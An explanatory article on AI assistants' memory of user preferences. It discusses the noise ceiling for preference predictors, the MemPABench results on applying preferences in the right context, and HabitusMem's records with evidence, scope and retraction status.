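Suppose that a person truly prefers one of the two answers, but reports the wrong one with probability e each time. The two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong:

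agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If agreement is 0.68, e is 0.2. A predictor that always gave the person's true preference would match a single report 80% of the time, and no predictor could do better on average.

The calculation assumes that preferences did not change in three days, that the errors were independent, and that e was the same for every person and pair. If people remembered their first answers and repeated them, the errors were not independent and e is higher than calculated. If some preferences changed, e is lower.

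The 80% limit also depends on assuming that e is constant. If people always gave the same report for 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%, agreement would again be 68%, since half of the coin tosses would match. But a perfect predictor would also be right only 68% of the time. If e can vary between pairs and the other assumptions hold, the limit is between 68% and 80%.

The treatment of ties adds more uncertainty. Participants had preferred one answer in all 75 pairs the first time. The researchers counted a repeat judgement of "about the same" as a disagreement, but do not report how often this happened. In the whole study, 18% of judgements were ties. If the repeats included ties at about that rate, or 13 of the 75, participants switched to the other answer in only 11 cases. Among the remaining 62 pairs, agreement would be 82%, e would be about 0.1, and the limit with a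 constant e would be about 90%.

Finally, 75 repeats from ten people is a small sample. The 95% interval for the agreement is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to limits of 69% to 88% if e is constant, even before allowing for ties.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses the repeated judgments to assess its own predictor, which scores pairs of answers on 12 features, such as length and whether the memories are relevant. It correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always choosing the answer without memory. The paper describes this as approaching the 73.9% agreement between repeated judgments for pairs that people had initially judged "much better". But the agreement rate is the highest accuracy a predictor can reach only in the extreme case where people judge some pairs the same way every time and the rest at random. If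 the error rate e is the same for every pair, 73.9% agreement gives a limit of about 85%, so there may be a good deal of room for improvement.

### Using a preference in the wrong context

People also have preferences about how an assistant helps them, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. These preferences often depend on the setting. Nadia may be happy for an assistant to reply to routine work emails by itself but want to approve every message to her family.

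Li, Chen and colleagues built MemPABench to test such preferences. Its four simulated users are based on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and places changed so that models could not rely on knowledge of the shows. Each user has 14 preferences at work and 14 counterparts in private life, and 18 of the 56 pairs across the four users differ. The users reveal their preferences by reacting to what the assistant does in 99 sessions across four simulated months. For each user, five events each change one preference.

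Li, Chen and colleagues tested the four kinds of memory with four language models. The table shows how often the assistant chose the right setting at the end, how often it was right in both contexts when they differed, and how often it was right both before and after a change.

| Memory | Right at the end | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
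| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Stored messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Right setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would give 45.2% in the first column, so the three systems that search their memories added almost nothing. Li, Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the assistants' inputs at the time of choice for a relevant preference. They found one in 60 of 111 cases with file memory, but in only 7 of 334 with the other three systems.

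In one case, all four systems had stored a user's objection to a reminder that the assistant sent without being asked. When a similar decision came up, the search through stored messages returned the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant chose to send more reminders. The most similar text was not the most useful, as with the life events in HorizonBench.

File memory avoids this problem because the assistant reads everything in the file, but it did not help the assistant keep the two contexts separate. One user had asked the assistant to handle personal tasks one at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant also followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together. In 26.9% of the pairs whose settings differed between contexts, an assistant with file memory used one context's setting in both. Some of these errors may not come from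 memory, since an assistant that always chooses its default setting can produce the same pattern.

File memory's lower score for both contexts, 14.4% against 21.8%, is also weak evidence that it does harm, because the difference is between one and two of the 18 pairs. The four users are also atypical. They are comedy characters, who have unusually strong habits, and the researchers had to choose some of their preferences because the scripts contained no usable evidence for them.

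The assistant sometimes chose the right setting and then failed to follow it. In one case, the input specified that the user wanted no explanation of the assistant's reasoning. The assistant selected that setting but still gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". Even when the assistant had selected the setting correctly, an automatic judge approved only 60% of replies for the five hardest settings, which included short answers and hidden reasoning. It approved 95% for the other 25.

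### Notes with evidence, scope and status

A note could include the information needed to apply it correctly. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, propose records with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The note about Nadia's films might then be:

prefers non-violent films | evidence: one request in May | scope: watching with her parents | status: active

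The evidence field shows that the claim rests on one request, and the scope field limits it to evenings with her parents. The status can be "active", "superseded" if a newer preference has replaced the claim, or "retracted" if she has asked the assistant to stop using it.

HabitusMem writes new records for each request instead of keeping a fixed set of notes. A small language model reads part of the conversation history and records only what matters for that request. The assistant then reads these records instead of the history. In one test, the records were typically 515 tokens long, compared with 31,855 for the history.

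PersonaMem-v2 tests assistants with 5,000 questions about users' preferences. The memory system HabitusMem scored higher on it than other memory systems, but lower than the full history. An assistant using the language model Qwen got 53.7% right with HabitusMem, 48.9% with the next-best memory system and 56.9% with the full history. With DeepSeek, the scores were 48.4%, 43.8% and about 52%. In a test of practical tasks such as placing orders, assistants with HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts at about 13% of tasks. This was roughly the same as with the full history for Qwen and slightly better for DeepSeek.

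Tailoring the notes to the request contributed much more to the advantage than the extra fields did. Lu and colleagues trained a version that wrote plain notes, and it scored only 1.3 points lower with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with DeepSeek. Without the request, the scores fell to 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek.

PersonaMem-v2 is also a limited test of whether a system keeps up with changing preferences. HabitusMem's small model reads only the beginning of each history, so it misses any later changes. When Lu and colleagues gave it mostly recent conversation instead, accuracy with Qwen fell by three points. Much of the information needed to answer the questions therefore seems to come early in the histories.

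Constructed questions test more directly whether assistants use the fields. The table shows how many of the ten questions for each situation each assistant answered correctly.

| Situation | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Preference still active | 10 | 10 |
| Preference replaced by a newer one | 9 | 9 |
| Preference applies only with a partner, user is alone | 10 | 2 |
| Preference retracted by the user | 1 | 2 |

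The small model had recorded the limited scope and the retraction correctly every time, so these failures came from the assistants that read the records. With DeepSeek, the assistant might still suggest gentle films when Nadia is alone, even if it has a perfect note that they are for watching with her parents.

Ten questions is a small sample, and the fixed answer options may have made some situations harder than in a real conversation. In another example, a user asked the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture and later wanted inspiration for a renovation. The assistant read the retracted record and correctly rejected three replies that mentioned the old preference. Lu and colleagues argue that the assistant needed the record to recognise what to avoid.

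Labelling a preference record as retracted is useful when an assistant chooses between ready-made replies. When the assistant writes its own replies, leaving the retracted record out of its input would be safer than relying on the label. The software would also have to exclude the old messages that the record came from, or the assistant could infer the same preference again.
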